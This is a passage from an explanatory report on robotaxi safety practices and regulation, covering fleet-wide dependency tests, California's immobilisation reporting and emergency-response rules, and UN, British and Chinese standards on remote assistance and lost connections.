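The method still depends on a list of the shared services that the developer knows about. If two mobile networks use the same underground cable, switching off one network at a time will not reveal it. A simulation may also assume that operators stay calm and answer every request in one minute. The developer can test that assumption cheaply by sending real operators 250 simulated requests in an hour. Among these practices, a test of the whole fleet comes closest to measuring a dependency before the public is exposed to it, yet the State Assembly's summary of California's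 new rules doesn't mention such a test.

### Learning from other companies' incidents

A hazard that is new to one developer may have occurred in another's fleet. As described earlier, a 10,000-hour test has only about a 10% chance of encountering a scenario that arises once in 100,000 hours. If ten developers each test for 10,000 hours on similar roads, the chance that at least one of them encounters it is 63%, and sharing reports would let the others learn about it.

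The main federal reporting requirement for automated vehicles in the United States covers crashes, so it doesn't apply when a fleet blocks a street without hitting anything. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before its June 2026 hearing.

California now also requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations". They must include how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it stood on rail tracks, and whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer were immobilised at once. The last item is unusually valuable because it gives the state a record of shared failures that would otherwise seem separate. To detect when a problem with a shared mobile network stops two companies' vehicles together, the regulator would have to compare the times in their reports.

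However, the definition covers a stop in a traffic lane only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Read literally, it would have required Waymo to report at most about 64 of its 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout, because the other cars eventually drove on by themselves. The reports would have shown the cars that needed rescuing but left out most of the overload that had delayed them. A requirement to report every stop over two minutes would show the problem much better, although it would also include some ordinary traffic jams.

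California no longer requires companies testing automated vehicles to report each time a test driver took control for safety. They must instead report system failures that made a driver take over, and hard braking on faster roads. Hard braking can be an early sign that a vehicle is reacting to objects that aren't there, a hazard that may never appear in injury figures.

Police can also issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. The police do not have to send the state a copy, so the state relies on the manufacturer to report its own vehicles' alleged violations.

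### Which practices have a measured effect?

The evidence is strongest for a second, separate search for hazards. In each comparison of two methods or teams described earlier, the second search found hazards or causes that the first had missed. Those studies did not measure how many accidents the extra findings prevented.

Historical evidence also supports finding and removing the cause of each failure. The four launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues studied became much safer under such a policy, but there was no similar programme that left its failures uncorrected to compare them with. Fixes can also fail, as Waymo's school bus update did.

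Developers and regulators can calculate how often a stopping rule would catch a bad fleet during staged expansion, but the result holds only if the developer obeys the rule and near misses are recorded accurately. Tests that switch off a shared service directly measure how one fleet behaves, but they do not show that companies that run such tests have fewer accidents.

The argument for using defeaters, SACE and UL 4600's indicators rests mainly on expert judgement. Hawkins demonstrates his method on a simplified pump, and version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, still refers to "planned case studies and future experiments". The reasoning behind these practices is sound, and they cost little compared with a recall, but following them does not show that a developer's hazard list is complete.

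Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment in which 40 teams receive the same safety case with ten planted faults, five of them missing hazards and five hidden dependencies. Half the teams would have to write defeaters, and the other half would review the case in their usual way. Comparing how many faults of each kind the two groups found would show whether writing defeaters helps, and with which kind.

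### Rules on remote help and lost connections

The legal effect of the UN rules adopted in June 2026 depends on which of two treaties a country applies them under. According to The Korea Herald, countries that apply the version under a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

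Remote assistance is a weak point in these rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of one proposal, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". The proposal is for the drafters to distinguish monitoring, assistance and intervention and to specify which the regulation covers. The drafting group has since listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original version does not address, and safety case requirements among the items to improve.

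Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to describe how a vehicle responds to failures, including its use of redundant and diverse systems, and to document the limits of each simulator. Both would help an assessor look for dependencies, but describing two different systems does not show that they fail independently. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases for the training of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. Any such case that relies on several layers of protection would likewise need evidence, beyond a list of the layers, that they do not fail together.

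California's rules are more specific about emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to staff a dedicated phone line at all hours and answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials near a vehicle must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link. If companies had met that standard during the San Francisco blackout, the city's dispatchers would have avoided most of their time on hold.

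A company can meet a 30-second limit for answering the telephone on quiet days and still fail it in a blackout. The rule requires remote support staff who know the vehicle's situation to answer, and these may be the same people who handle requests from the cars. Regulators could test the line during a simulated fleet-wide failure, or require separate staff to answer it.

The state can now also respond to problems by reducing the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or by requiring a human on board. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. Before it had these powers, the state could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cutting the fleet is particularly useful when a shared service is overloaded, because it reduces the load before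 anyone has found the cause.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) is industry guidance on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants. Better training reduces individual mistakes, but it won't help much if two well-trained people receive 250 requests an hour.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles with no responsible driver on board. It also makes it an offence to give regulators false safety information or withhold information they need, which hazard analysis cannot prevent. The Act creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Their findings could help other companies identify hazards they have missed. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

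China's draft rules go furthest on lost connections. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft of a mandatory national standard would require the vehicle's own systems to respond reasonably when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, without passing the problem to remote staff.

The government published the final standard in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechNode reports that the standard covers remote assistance. The ministry's summary, reprinted in ITHome's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施*, describes an inspection of whether each product's safety file is complete and robust, followed by tests at an independent laboratory. The summary does not mention the draft clause on lost communications.

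Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard introduces a unified system of test scenarios. This makes results easier to compare, but if the common set omits a scenario, every manufacturer could pass without being tested on it.

The draft clause would make cars less dependent on the network, since a car that can handle a lost connection by itself can clear the road without it. How much the clause helps depends on what regulators accept as a reasonable response. A car that loses its connection and stops in the middle lane has also acted on its own, but if a hundred cars do so at once, they still block the road. To prevent that, the standard would have to require each car to leave the traffic lane where it safely can, and the tests would have to disconnect many cars at the same time.
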